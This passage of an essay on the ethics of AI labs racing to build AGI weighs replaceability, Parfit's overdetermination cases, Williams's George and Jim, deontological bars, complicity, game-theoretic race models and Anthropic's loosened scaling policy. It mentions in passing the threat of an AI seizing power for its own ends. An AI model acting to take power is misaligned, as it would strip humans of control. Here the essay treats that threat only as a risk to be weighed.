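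Glover's main answer is that the scientist has not counted all the consequences. A scientist who turned down the weapons job could look for more useful research, while the person who took it instead might not have cared whether their work was useful. Taking the job also makes it more respectable to colleagues, and makes it hard to campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover accepts that these side effects do not always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other offers might be right to take the job. But he says that it could matter a great deal if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell refused to go along with everyone else. Someone who runs one of the world's four leading AI labs is more like Russell than like the obscure scientist. Whatever signal closing the lab sent, its leader could also put a great deal of money, computing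 power and talent to other uses.

Glover also considers people who say that their own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred hungry bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers still have no lunch. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's contribution as a fraction of the harm, not as zero.

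The same is true of a small lab, or a single engineer, who speeds up the race by an amount nobody could detect. Raising the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point adds 800,000 expected deaths.

### Is a lab like an employee?

The philosopher William MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives the most detailed defence of replaceability in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who is thinking of working for a charity, where she would save ten lives a week. If the charity would otherwise hire someone who saves nine, Sophie's real contribution is one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity, she causes no more pollution than the engineer who would have had her job, and the charity's beneficiaries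 gain. He thinks even the people most harmed by climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, whom people admire even though he ran factories that supplied the German army. Schindler used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill does not extend the argument to work such as contract killing. He is also discussing what would do the most good, which may differ from what a person is obliged to do.

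If the leader's figures are right, this argument works well for the lab, because everyone on Earth is safer if it stays in the race. Anyone who trusts those figures and cares only about surviving would want it to stay. But unlike Schindler, who deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have, a frontier lab has to move about as fast as its rivals, or it will lose the chance of winning that makes it useful.

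A lab also differs from an employee because it doesn't take another's place. The petrochemical company has one vacancy, so if Sophie takes the job, another engineer cannot. The AGI race has no fixed number of places, so when a new lab joins, the others carry on and one more lab is training dangerous models. If the leader resigned, the board would appoint a replacement, and MacAskill's reasoning would apply quite well. If the leader closed the company, its three rivals would remain, but they wouldn't be replacements, because they were already in the race.

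Arms sales are an intermediate case. Politicians who defend selling weapons to oppressive governments often say that the buyers would get them elsewhere. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, the political theorist James Christensen mentions the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond as an example. Christensen thinks this defence will often fail, and argues that the sales do harm the regimes' victims. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a bolder claim, that it can be permissible and even laudable to arm Saudi Arabia. This has some plausibility if one sale really replaces another, because a government that buys a fighter jet from Britain may not need to buy one from a worse supplier, but the British sale replaces nothing if the government simply ends up with more weapons.

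80,000 Hours later became much more cautious about replaceability. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for sometimes presenting the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, or may have to hire somebody much less capable. Replaceability means that your real effect is smaller than it appears, but doesn’t establish how much smaller. If the harm is very large, halving your effect still leaves a very large harm.

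Replacement is uncertain for AI labs too. All three of the leader's rivals might fail to build AGI for their own reasons, for example because they run out of money. If they would fail anyway, the leader's lab creates a 10% risk by staying in the race that would not otherwise exist. Closing is safer if the chance that all three fail is above one in three. If they would fail only because the lab had closed, for example because they had been copying its research, the threshold drops to one in six. Those are high thresholds when all three rivals are well funded. They would be much easier to reach if the leader's lab were far ahead, but a lab in that position also has the weakest grounds for saying that someone else was about to do the same thing.

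### Two assassins

Suppose two assassins, X and Y, shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Philosophers call this overdetermination. X and Y can each say that the man would have died anyway. If we look only at the difference each assassin made, it seems that neither did anything wrong, which is absurd.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. For example, X and Y can both act wrongly by together killing a man, even if he would still have died had only one of them acted differently. Parfit identifies the members of the set by finding the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The man would have lived if X and Y had both acted differently. He would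 also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire's behaviour was irrelevant, so the smallest group is just X and Y.

We can apply this to the race if we treat being in danger as a kind of harm. If each lab will carry on whatever the others do, the danger ends only when all four stop. The smallest group that could end it then includes the leading lab, which cannot escape criticism by saying that the other three would carry on anyway.

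The answer may be different if the leader would close the lab as soon as the rivals closed theirs. The three rivals could then end the danger by themselves, and the leader would be outside the group. In a similar example from Parfit, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves someone else's life in the only way possible, which kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y acts rightly and that X is the real murderer, because the man would have lived if X had acted differently.

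This defence becomes less clear when all four leaders say they would stop if the others did. Any three could then end the danger by stopping, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit admits that his rule has this gap. If five people stand on a platform to lift trapped miners, and four would have been heavy enough, the rule doesn't determine which four saved them.

Parfit later gave up this approach. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he writes that we never need to appeal to the effects of sets of acts. If neither assassin knows about the other, each expects to cut a life short, which is enough to make it wrong for each to shoot. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each was wrong to agree, because this made the other more likely to go through with it. The difficult case is when they have no agreement but each is certain that the other will fire. Parfit then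 looks at why they fired. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects his original view and holds that people's intentions make the difference in cases like these.

In the 1988 draft, Parfit says that if refusing alone would do no harm, you should refuse whenever there is the slightest chance that enough other people will refuse too. This applies to a lab that is exactly as dangerous as its rivals, unless it is making them safer in some other way. Closing it would leave the risk at 30% at worst, and could reduce the risk if the race slowed down or the others stopped. Closing the leader's lab alone would raise the risk by five percentage points, so the leader is exempt from Parfit's rule, but only if the lab really is safer.

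### When every lab says the same thing

Every lab can say that the others would build AGI anyway, and this reasoning has helped create the race. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they worried that Google would get to AGI first. In 2021, people who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Each new company was a response to the danger that somebody else would build AGI badly, but also made it more likely that somebody would build it soon. Glover calls this kind of process a spiral. In a run on a currency, for example, people sell because others are selling, which leads more people to sell.

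The argument is also unreliable when everyone uses it, because at most one lab can be safer than all the others. Suppose all four labs are equally dangerous, and each lab after the first adds two points to the risk by making everyone hurry. A single lab would create a 24% risk, and four labs create a 30% risk. But each leader believes their own lab's risk is 20 points lower than its rivals', so each expects their lab to remove five points of risk and add two. All four leaders stay in the race because each thinks they are making the world three points safer, but together they make it six points more dangerous than it would be with one lab.

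A leader can test whether the argument is sincere by imagining that all three rivals have stopped. If the rivals were the leader's only reason for racing, the leader should then stop too. OpenAI makes a roughly similar promise in its charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the charter's concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

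Carlsmith considers the suggestion that each lab should follow the policy it would like all of them to follow, and so stop racing. He rejects it because some people in the race, and some who might join it, seem determined to carry on whatever anyone else does. This is a good objection to one lab stopping alone, but it does not show that the more cautious labs should all keep racing.

Suppose that the leader's original figures are right, that each extra lab adds two percentage points of risk through haste, and that one of the three rivals will never stop. If the leader closes the lab alone, the risk rises from 25% to 28%. If the leader and the two other rivals all close, the remaining lab has nobody to race against and the risk falls to 24%. So the leader is right not to stop alone, but the three would do better to stop together, even if the fourth carries on. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit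 says of choices like this that someone who has done the best they could, given what everyone else was doing, may still not have done what they ought. If they could have persuaded the others to join them in something better, they ought to have done that.

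## Is there a rule against taking part, even to make things less bad?

Even if the leader's figures are right and everyone on Earth is five percentage points safer with the lab in the race, it could be wrong to stay. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five who need organs. Philosophers call a rule a constraint if it forbids a kind of act even when the act would have better results. People who write about AI often call it a deontological bar, after deontology, the part of ethics that deals with duties. If there is a constraint against building a machine that may kill everyone, the leader breaks it by carrying on.

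Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, invented a chemist called George to show what goes wrong when we judge actions only by their results. George has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and he can't find a job. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he is opposed to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and would probably do the research faster. The older man made the offer partly because this rival's zeal alarms him.

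Glover's weapons scientist could say only that someone else would do the same work. George has a better case for taking the job, because he would slow the weapons down. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, would say that George should obviously accept, but Williams disagrees.

Williams thinks utilitarians go wrong by holding people responsible for too much. If only results matter, I am as responsible for whatever I fail to prevent, including harm that other people cause, as for what I do myself. Williams calls this negative responsibility. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

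Williams connects this to integrity, in a sense broader than honesty. People's lives are partly about their commitments, which might be to a cause, to a person or to opposing cruelty. A utilitarian expects George to give up his commitment to opposing chemical weapons as soon as doing so would have better consequences, and here it would have better consequences only because another chemist is keen on weapons. The rival's enthusiasm would then decide what George does with his life. Williams thinks it absurd to ask this of someone, and describes it as an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense.

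### Clean hands

The obvious objection to George's refusal is that it keeps his conscience clear while the weapons are developed sooner. Williams discusses it using a second, harder case. Jim, on a botanical expedition, wanders into a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim a guest's privilege of shooting one villager himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

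A utilitarian could say that refusing would be "self-indulgent squeamishness", since Jim's feelings count for almost nothing next to nineteen lives. Williams admits that this is a powerful accusation, but denies that it settles anything. The utilitarian is treating Jim's horror as an unpleasant experience, like a headache, that he ought to put up with for others' sake. But Jim feels horror because he thinks it would be wrong to shoot an innocent person. He may be mistaken, but calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is.

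Williams concludes that the utilitarian is wrong about George and probably, though not obviously, right about Jim. He also insists that Jim would not make the soldiers shoot by refusing. If the captain said that Jim had left him no alternative, he would be lying. Similarly, a leader who closed the lab would not make a rival build a lethal AGI, even if keeping it open would have made that outcome less likely.

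The shutdown case resembles Jim's in one important way, because the people the leader endangers would otherwise be in more danger from someone else. If Jim picks his victim at random, each villager's chance of dying falls from certainty to one in twenty. If the leader stays, each person's chance of being in a catastrophe falls from 30% to 25%. George's case has no such clear beneficiaries, and much less is at stake.

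But the villagers ask Jim to shoot, whereas hardly anyone has asked the leader to build AGI. Jim also arrived by accident, while the leader has spent years running one of the companies in the race. Williams warned that examples like his start in the middle and so hide questions about how the person got there. Someone who helped create a dilemma may have to choose the lesser evil, as Jim does, and still be at fault for helping to create it.

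Integrity is also a poor basis for a charge against the leader, because what it requires depends on what a person cares about. It explains why an engineer who dreads AGI might rightly turn down a job at even the safest lab. It gives no such reason to George's rival, who has no commitment against weapons. Some lab leaders have arranged their whole lives around building AGI safely, and for them integrity is, if anything, a reason to stay. To show that the leader acts wrongly, a critic would need a rule that binds people whatever their commitments are.

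### The less brutal guard

In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tries to work out where such rules come from. He starts with a disagreement among people who fear AI. Some help the least irresponsible labs in the hope that those labs win, while others want to pause or ban the research. Those who want a pause or ban worry that the first group is breaking a rule by supporting companies that may end the world. Those who help the labs worry that the second group is breaking one by starting a mass political movement that may attract violent or dishonest allies.

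Alexander begins with a rule that nearly everyone accepts, that you should not assassinate an elected leader, even one whose policies will kill thousands of people. He gives two reasons. First, you may be wrong about the results, because the killing might lead to chaos or tyranny instead of a better government. Second, you may be right, but far more people believe they can forecast such things than can, so you should suspect that you are one of the deluded ones. Even if you aren't, the only stable arrangement is for everybody to refuse, including good forecasters.

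Both reasons apply to AI labs, since every leader can believe that their own lab is the careful one. If this leader's figures are correct, the first reason no longer applies, but the second still does, because a rule that exempts safer labs will in practice exempt every lab whose leader believes it is safer.

Alexander then mentions a Twitter poll on whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you thought you could get away with being only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Taking the job would have good consequences, since the prisoners would suffer a little less. Most people who feel it would still be wrong probably think there is a rule against taking part, and Alexander looks for a test that would explain it.

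The best-known test comes from Immanuel Kant. As Alexander states it, you should act as if your maxim, the principle behind your choice, would become a general law. This rules out assassination, because a country where everyone shot the leaders they disliked would fall apart. But Alexander thinks the test gives the wrong answer about Ukraine's army. It implies that Ukraine should abolish its army, because there would be no more war if every country did so, even though it would be a disaster for Ukraine to do this alone.

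Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, says that Kant's theory seems to leave us powerless against evil, because it tells us to live up to an ideal whatever other people do. The usual example is a murderer at your door who asks where your friend is hiding. According to *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, her solution is to use two of Kant's principles at different times. His principle about respecting humanity forbids lying even to the murderer. But when strictly obeying it would make you a tool of evil, you may fall back on the looser test of whether everyone could act on your maxim. Lying to a murderer who hides his purpose passes that test, because he doesn't know you have seen through him, so the lie would work even if everyone told it.

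A lab leader would find it harder to use this way out. The maxim would be something like "build AGI if your rivals would build it more dangerously", and its purpose is to make the world safer. If every lab that believed itself the safest acted on this maxim, they would crowd the race and increase the danger for everyone. Unlike the lie, then, the maxim defeats its own purpose when everyone adopts it.

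Alexander repairs Kant's test differently. He first suggests that you should not be the first to break a norm that is generally working. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, because other countries already have armies. But Alexander thinks it would be wrong to exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog, and the rule would allow that, because the internet has no working norm against mild misinformation.

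Alexander's final version of the rule is that you should not do something that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that keeping to it would mean cooperating with an enemy who breaks it. Ukraine can keep its army because an invader would take advantage if it disarmed. Alexander still can't mislead his readers, because other bloggers' exaggerations are not aimed at him and don't guarantee that he will lose. He worries about how much he would have to lose for the exception to apply. He decides that 10% fewer subscriptions would not be enough, but he has no principle for setting the threshold.

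He then applies this to AI. Many companies, with tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, already break any norm against supporting an AI company. Nor is there a group of people holding back from supporting the worst labs, whom supporters of the best labs would be betraying. He concludes that neither side of the quarrel is breaking a bar at the moment. (*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* replies that a bar like this binds only people who think the lab is dangerous, but the leader does think so.)

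### Does the guard sink the test?

Alexander notices that the same reasoning would let someone take the guard's job, since the camp is full of guards and the norm against working there has therefore broken down too. He thinks that to refuse the job, you would have to act as if everyone else would follow your rule even though you know they won't. But the same approach would require Ukraine to disarm, and he doesn't resolve this problem.

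This would be a serious objection to Alexander's test if the test really had that result, but he may be conceding too much. He judges AI companies only by whether the norm is broken and whether anyone still keeps to it. That is the first version of the test, which he had already given up because of the misleading blog. Under the final version, it also matters whether an enemy would take advantage of your restraint. Someone who refuses to be a guard gives the other guards no advantage, because they are not competing with that person. On this reading, the test still rules out the job.

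The leader's position is closer to Ukraine's, because the rivals would gain customers, researchers and a better chance of winning if the lab closed. But Ukraine's army mainly endangers its invaders, while the leader's lab has a 2.5% chance of causing a catastrophe for everybody, including people in countries with no AI industry. A closer comparison would be a country that defended itself with a weapon that had a 2.5% chance of wiping out humanity. Few people would say that the right of self-defence covers such a weapon, though some might change their minds if it made the enemy less likely to use a worse one.

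So the final version doesn't clearly acquit the leader. It depends on whether a five-point rise in the risk of catastrophe is a large enough loss to release someone from the rule. Deciding that means adding up results, which is how the rule was meant to stop people from settling such matters.

Perhaps we should instead accept that taking the guard's job could be right. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, studies two lawyers who stayed in their posts in Nazi Germany and could claim to have made things less bad. Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis and became a martyr of the resistance. Bernhard Lösener was a Nazi by conviction and the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on the persecution of Jews. He worked on drafting the Nuremberg race laws in 1935, and later claimed to have secretly fought the persecution from the inside. Luban says both men saved lives.

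The political theorist Hannah Arendt was critical of officials who said they had stayed in their posts under the Nazis to prevent something worse. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she describes how they claimed after the war that those who withdrew had thought only of saving their own souls. She allows that staying might have made political sense if it had led to an early attempt to overthrow Hitler. But the people who used this defence were generally civil servants whose expertise the regime needed to function, not the conspirators. She warned, in a line that Luban quotes, that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil".

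Luban finds her view too stark and simple, which seems right in Moltke's case. But he agrees that staying carries two moral risks. People who stay may slowly lose their own sense of what is wrong, and by coming to work every day they make the work look normal to their colleagues. The guard's calculation leaves out both risks. A guard who starts at 90% of the usual brutality loses the justification for staying after getting only ten points worse, and may find it hard to notice the change. A lab leader who is safer than the rivals at the time of the decision could drift in the same way.

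Carlsmith has a more favourable intuition about people who work at AI companies. He accepts that a job with good consequences might still be forbidden, and he doesn't try to settle the matter in general. But he knows people who work on AI safety inside organisations that he thinks are more likely than Anthropic to be doing harm overall, and it seems to him that they are right to be there. If so, no blanket rule forbids joining a harmful organisation. A safety researcher, however, can often do useful work without making the dangerous thing, whereas the guard has to be brutal to keep the job and the leader has to build frontier models to stay in the race.

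### A hard line for every lab

Some people think the rule should forbid building AGI at all, even for a lab that is safer than its competitors. The main rival view is that being safer can justify building it. Participants discuss both views under *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. One asks about somebody at Anthropic who puts the risk at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. Another doubts that the public would be reassured to hear that Anthropic's share of the danger was comparatively small, and suspects most people would say that it is not okay to risk extinction at all.

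Someone then raises a fair challenge to the guess about public opinion by asking why there were no worldwide riots against the people who built nuclear weapons, which also endangered everyone. The answer in the thread is that a country wants nuclear weapons if its enemy has them, so that neither side uses them. A second lab with a dangerous AI doesn't deter the first in this way, and each lab adds to the pressure to hurry.

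The longest argument in the thread is between a critic of the labs and a defender of plans like Anthropic's. The critic accepts that consequences matter in the end, but argues that people are bad at working out all the consequences of their actions and so do better if they treat some things as off limits. The critic thinks "don't build a doomsday machine" is as simple and natural a rule as "don't murder". If a civilisation destroyed itself in a race, the critic argues, it would be obvious in hindsight that it should have drawn the line at building the machine and competing to be first. The critic concludes that the rule applies to every lab, including one that is a little more likely than the others to pull back in time.

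To show that good results don't excuse crossing a line, the critic imagines an assassin who is about to kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other. The critic says you should still be prosecuted for murder if you do. This is nearly Jim's case, with two victims instead of twenty, and Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. There may be good reasons to prosecute anyone who kills in these circumstances, but that doesn't prove that every such killing is wrong.

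The defender replies that murder differs from building AGI in two ways. Everybody gains from a shared rule against murder, and each murder weakens that rule, whereas the other labs would keep racing if Anthropic stopped. More importantly, a person you don't murder lives, but everyone may die even if you don't race to AGI, because somebody else may build it.

The critic doesn't accept the second difference. If several groups are plotting to kill Bob, you still may not try to kill him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed. Like Bostrom, the defender appeals to risky surgery on a dying patient, and the critic objects that the patient has to consent.

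Anyone who tries to murder Bob wants him dead, which is the main reason his case sounds decisive. The leader wants nobody dead, and is adding a new danger to reduce the total danger to the same people. Doctors sometimes do this without consent, when a patient is unconscious and will probably die without an operation, but they may do it only because the patient can't answer. The leader can't get consent from eight billion people, but can tell governments and voters plainly what the danger is and ask them to decide. A leader who goes ahead without telling them doesn't have the doctors' justification.

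The critic makes a similar exception. Building a possible doomsday machine might be only "morally murky" if the company said loudly and publicly that it was doing so, urged the government to shut down the whole industry, and lobbied seriously for that. The defender takes this as a sign that they agree in principle and disagree only about how much it takes to justify taking part. A third participant explains that the exception is more like asking for consent than like having a good enough reason. That reading seems better, because a rule against entering other people's houses can allow you in when you are invited and still be a firm rule, one that forbids burglary even by someone who would do less damage than other burglars.

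The defender also asks whether countries should give up their nuclear weapons unilaterally. The critic replies that if nuclear winter seriously threatened humanity's existence, disarming alone might well be right, and a country should at the very least campaign openly for everyone to disarm. This answer is consistent, but if the leader's figures are right, being the only one to follow a strict rule against taking part means another 400 million expected deaths. A leader who believed those figures would need a very strong reason to accept that, and the benefits of a shared rule are a weak reason while nobody else is following it.

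### Acting on the policy you want for everyone

Another argument for stopping doesn't depend on a constraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both confess than if they both keep quiet. Similarly, each lab may do better by racing, even though all of them would be better off if nobody raced. Now suppose the three rivals are run by exact copies of the leader, who share the leader's beliefs and way of reasoning. The copies will make the same decision as the leader, even if they never speak to each other. The leader should then close the lab, because if the leader does, the other three labs will close too.

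Real rivals are not copies, but they may reason in similar ways, which is the basis for the proposal that each lab should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. Carlsmith replies that some companies would race regardless. Their decisions aren't correlated with those of a cautious lab, so a cautious lab can't influence them by choosing well. He mentions that the lab could instead act on the policy the reckless companies would adopt if they had better views, but he finds this less natural, and it would mean making decisions to suit hypothetical rivals.

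A single rival determined to keep racing makes a large difference to whether closing is the safer choice. Suppose again that each extra lab adds two points of risk through haste, so that the leader closing alone raises the risk from 25% to 28%. If all three rivals might reason as the leader does, closing could bring the risk down to zero, and it is safer if the chance of all three following is above about 11%. If one rival will never stop, the risk falls only to 24% even when the other two follow, and closing is safer only if the chance of both following is above 75%. Executives with different investors, temperaments and estimates of the danger are unlikely to reason that much alike.

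Carlsmith's answer therefore counts against the policy of stopping now whatever the others do. But a leader could want every lab to follow a different policy, similar to a sensible one for Ukraine: keep an army while the neighbours have theirs, avoid starting an arms race, and disarm when the others will. A lab with this policy would carry on for now, try not to speed up the others, and stop once enough of its rivals were ready to stop with it. If all four labs followed the policy, they could end the race, and a lab that followed it alone would not be letting someone worse win. A leader who would refuse to stop even on those terms can't use Carlsmith's answer, because that leader is one of the people who would keep racing whatever the others did.

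## Does being in a race excuse those who run in it?

Suppose the leader in the shutdown case was wrong about the lab, and it was just as dangerous as its three rivals. Then keeping it open made nobody safer. The leader might admit that closing it would have been right, but argue that nobody in a race is free to stop. Whether this excuse works depends on how competition affects the choices of the people in it.

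### The prisoner's dilemma

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Their players are countries, mainly the United States and China, and each fears that whoever builds AGI first will be able to dominate everybody else. Higher numbers are better, but only their order matters:

| | B holds back | B races |
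|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong and that racing is in nobody's interest. They first lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because they think people underrate the dangers. Solving alignment would stop an AI from seizing power for its own ends, but the winner could still use an obedient AGI to rule the world, and a country about to lose could start a war to prevent that. AI might also locate an enemy's missile submarines, which would make a nuclear first strike more tempting. New laws and treaties could reduce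 these dangers, but they take time, and so does safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives.

They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring domination. A country might need a very long lead, and its rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centres before it got one. Finally, they raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can share safety research and find ways to check on each other. Each country now does best by racing if its rival races and holding back if its rival holds back. With these payoffs, a country does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will race is below two thirds, though the exact figure means little.

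The last change matters most. Without it, racing is never the worse move. If the rival holds back, a player gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, the player gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even with the change, a player who is sure that the rival will race still scores higher by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what such a player should do, because they think no real country can be that sure. A country that races because it fears its rival will race may frighten the rival into doing so.

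The leader in the shutdown case claims to be nearly that sure. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could deny that a race between countries had begun, pointing out that governments were investing little in frontier AI and that researchers still moved between countries. It would be much harder to deny that the companies are racing now, because their own staff say they are.

### Why fear may not slow anyone down

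Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If the payoff when both race were −1 instead of 1, a player who expected the other to race would do better to stay out. But the fear of extinction gives that player a reason to stay out only if doing so makes the catastrophe less likely. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that it doesn't, and finds that the size of the catastrophe then has no effect on the race.

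In a small example of the model, two labs are ready to launch an AGI. Launching costs 10, and the prize is worth 100 to whoever launches first and nothing to the other. The AGI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each lab loses D, no matter which of them launched.

A lab that launches expects to gain 70 (70% of 100), spend 10 and lose 30% of D, which comes to 60 − 0.3D. A lab that lets its rival launch expects −0.3D. The difference is always 60, because D cancels out:

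| Cost of a catastrophe to each lab | Launch first | Let the rival launch | Advantage of launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | −30 | 60 |
| 1,000 | −240 | −300 | 60 |
| 10,000 | −2,940 | −3,000 | 60 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, a lab that launches expects to lose 240, and both labs would be better off if neither launched. Each will launch anyway, because it expects to lose 300 if it lets the other launch instead. Tan calls the range of such cases the suicide region. In this example, a lab will launch for any prize above about 14, though launching brings an expected gain only for prizes above about 443. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, the prize needed for an expected gain rises to 4,300, but labs will still launch for any prize above 14. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter either lab, and it widens the range of prizes for which they launch at an expected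 loss.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid the war, so the worse the war would be, the more reason it has to wait.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the winner takes everything, and both labs are equally likely to cause a catastrophe and would suffer equally from it. Most importantly, if one lab doesn't launch, the other certainly will, at once and with the same risk. If there is some chance that the rival will hold back too, D no longer cancels out. When the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, waiting is better if that chance is above 20%, and when the loss is 10,000, the threshold falls to 2%. So the prospect of a large enough catastrophe should deter a lab that has even slight doubts about whether its rival will launch.

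An earlier model, from a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reached a different result. As Tan describes it, both sides can settle on safe development if the harm from misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of moving first. Tan says the results differ because the players in the RAND study are deciding whether to race, while those in the newer model are already racing and assume their rival will speed up. If this is right, fear of misaligned AGI had the best chance of restraining the labs before they started racing.

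The leader in the shutdown case, by contrast, believes that rivals are more dangerous. If the leader's lab has a 10% risk and the rival a 30% risk, the advantage of launching first is 80 + 0.2D, so a worse catastrophe gives the leader more reason to hurry. Tan calls the added 0.2D a "saviour premium", and it can speed up a race between people who each think they are the careful one. But a leader who hurries for this reason is again arguing that the rival is more dangerous, rather than pleading helplessness, and that argument fails if the leader's lab was no safer.

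Tan also suggests that players can change the payoffs. If the two labs agreed in advance to split the prize equally, a lab's payoff would be 10 higher if it let its rival launch than if it launched itself, because it would get the same share without paying for the launch. Even if only one lab promised to share, its rival's advantage from launching first would fall from 60 to 25. A lab that blames its incentives can therefore be asked what it has done to change them. Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would do much, because it would leave the payoffs unchanged.

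Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has some level of ability and chooses how careful to be. The team whose ability minus caution is highest builds AI first, and greater caution makes its AI more likely to be safe. The model also includes "enmity", a measure of how much a team hates losing. It ranges from zero, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to one, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

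If ability and caution can affect the score equally and nobody knows how able any team is, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams with maximum enmity and 80% for five. Halving the enmity cuts these figures to zero and 60%. With no enmity there is no danger, however many teams compete. This matters for the excuse because a lab partly controls how much it minds losing. A leader who cared only about avoiding disaster would have no reason to cut corners against equally careful rivals, though reckless rivals might still provide one.

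### Explaining is not excusing

All these models assume that players will do whatever serves their interests, and then derive what that is. This can explain why labs race. But even in the prisoner's dilemma each player has two options, and the models don't show that choosing the one with the lower payoff is too much to ask of a player.

Suppose a haulage company stops inspecting its lorries' brakes because its competitors have stopped and it can no longer match their prices. If one of the lorries kills a family, the competition explains why the company skipped the inspections. But few people would excuse the company, because it could have lost money or gone out of business instead.

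Duress is a better excuse. Nobody blames a bank clerk for opening the safe at gunpoint, because we can't reasonably expect people to die to protect a bank's money. But a threat can't excuse everything. English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, even for someone who would have been killed for refusing.

A leader who closes a lab may lose a fortune and a life's work but won't be shot, and those losses are more like the haulage company's than the clerk's. A rival's AGI is a grave enough threat, since it might kill the leader along with everybody else. But if the leader's lab is as dangerous as its rivals, the risk is 30% whether or not it closes. The leader then gains no protection by carrying on, whereas the clerk avoids being shot. If the lab really is safer, the leader has a possible justification and doesn't need an excuse.

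Pressure can reduce blame without removing it. Doing the right thing is harder when investors, colleagues and competitors all push the other way, and we usually blame people less for failing at something hard. Pressure reduces blame more for a junior engineer with a family and a visa that depends on the job than for a rich executive who chose the company's strategy.

Anthropic doesn't claim that being in a race fully excuses it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its AI model Claude to have, calls Anthropic's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet". The bet is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. Anthropic also writes that competition shapes what it does, and that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution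 and less commercial pressure. But it adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

Anthropic has nevertheless cited competition as a reason for loosening its rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

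The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a fuller explanation, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company says this "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, but concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

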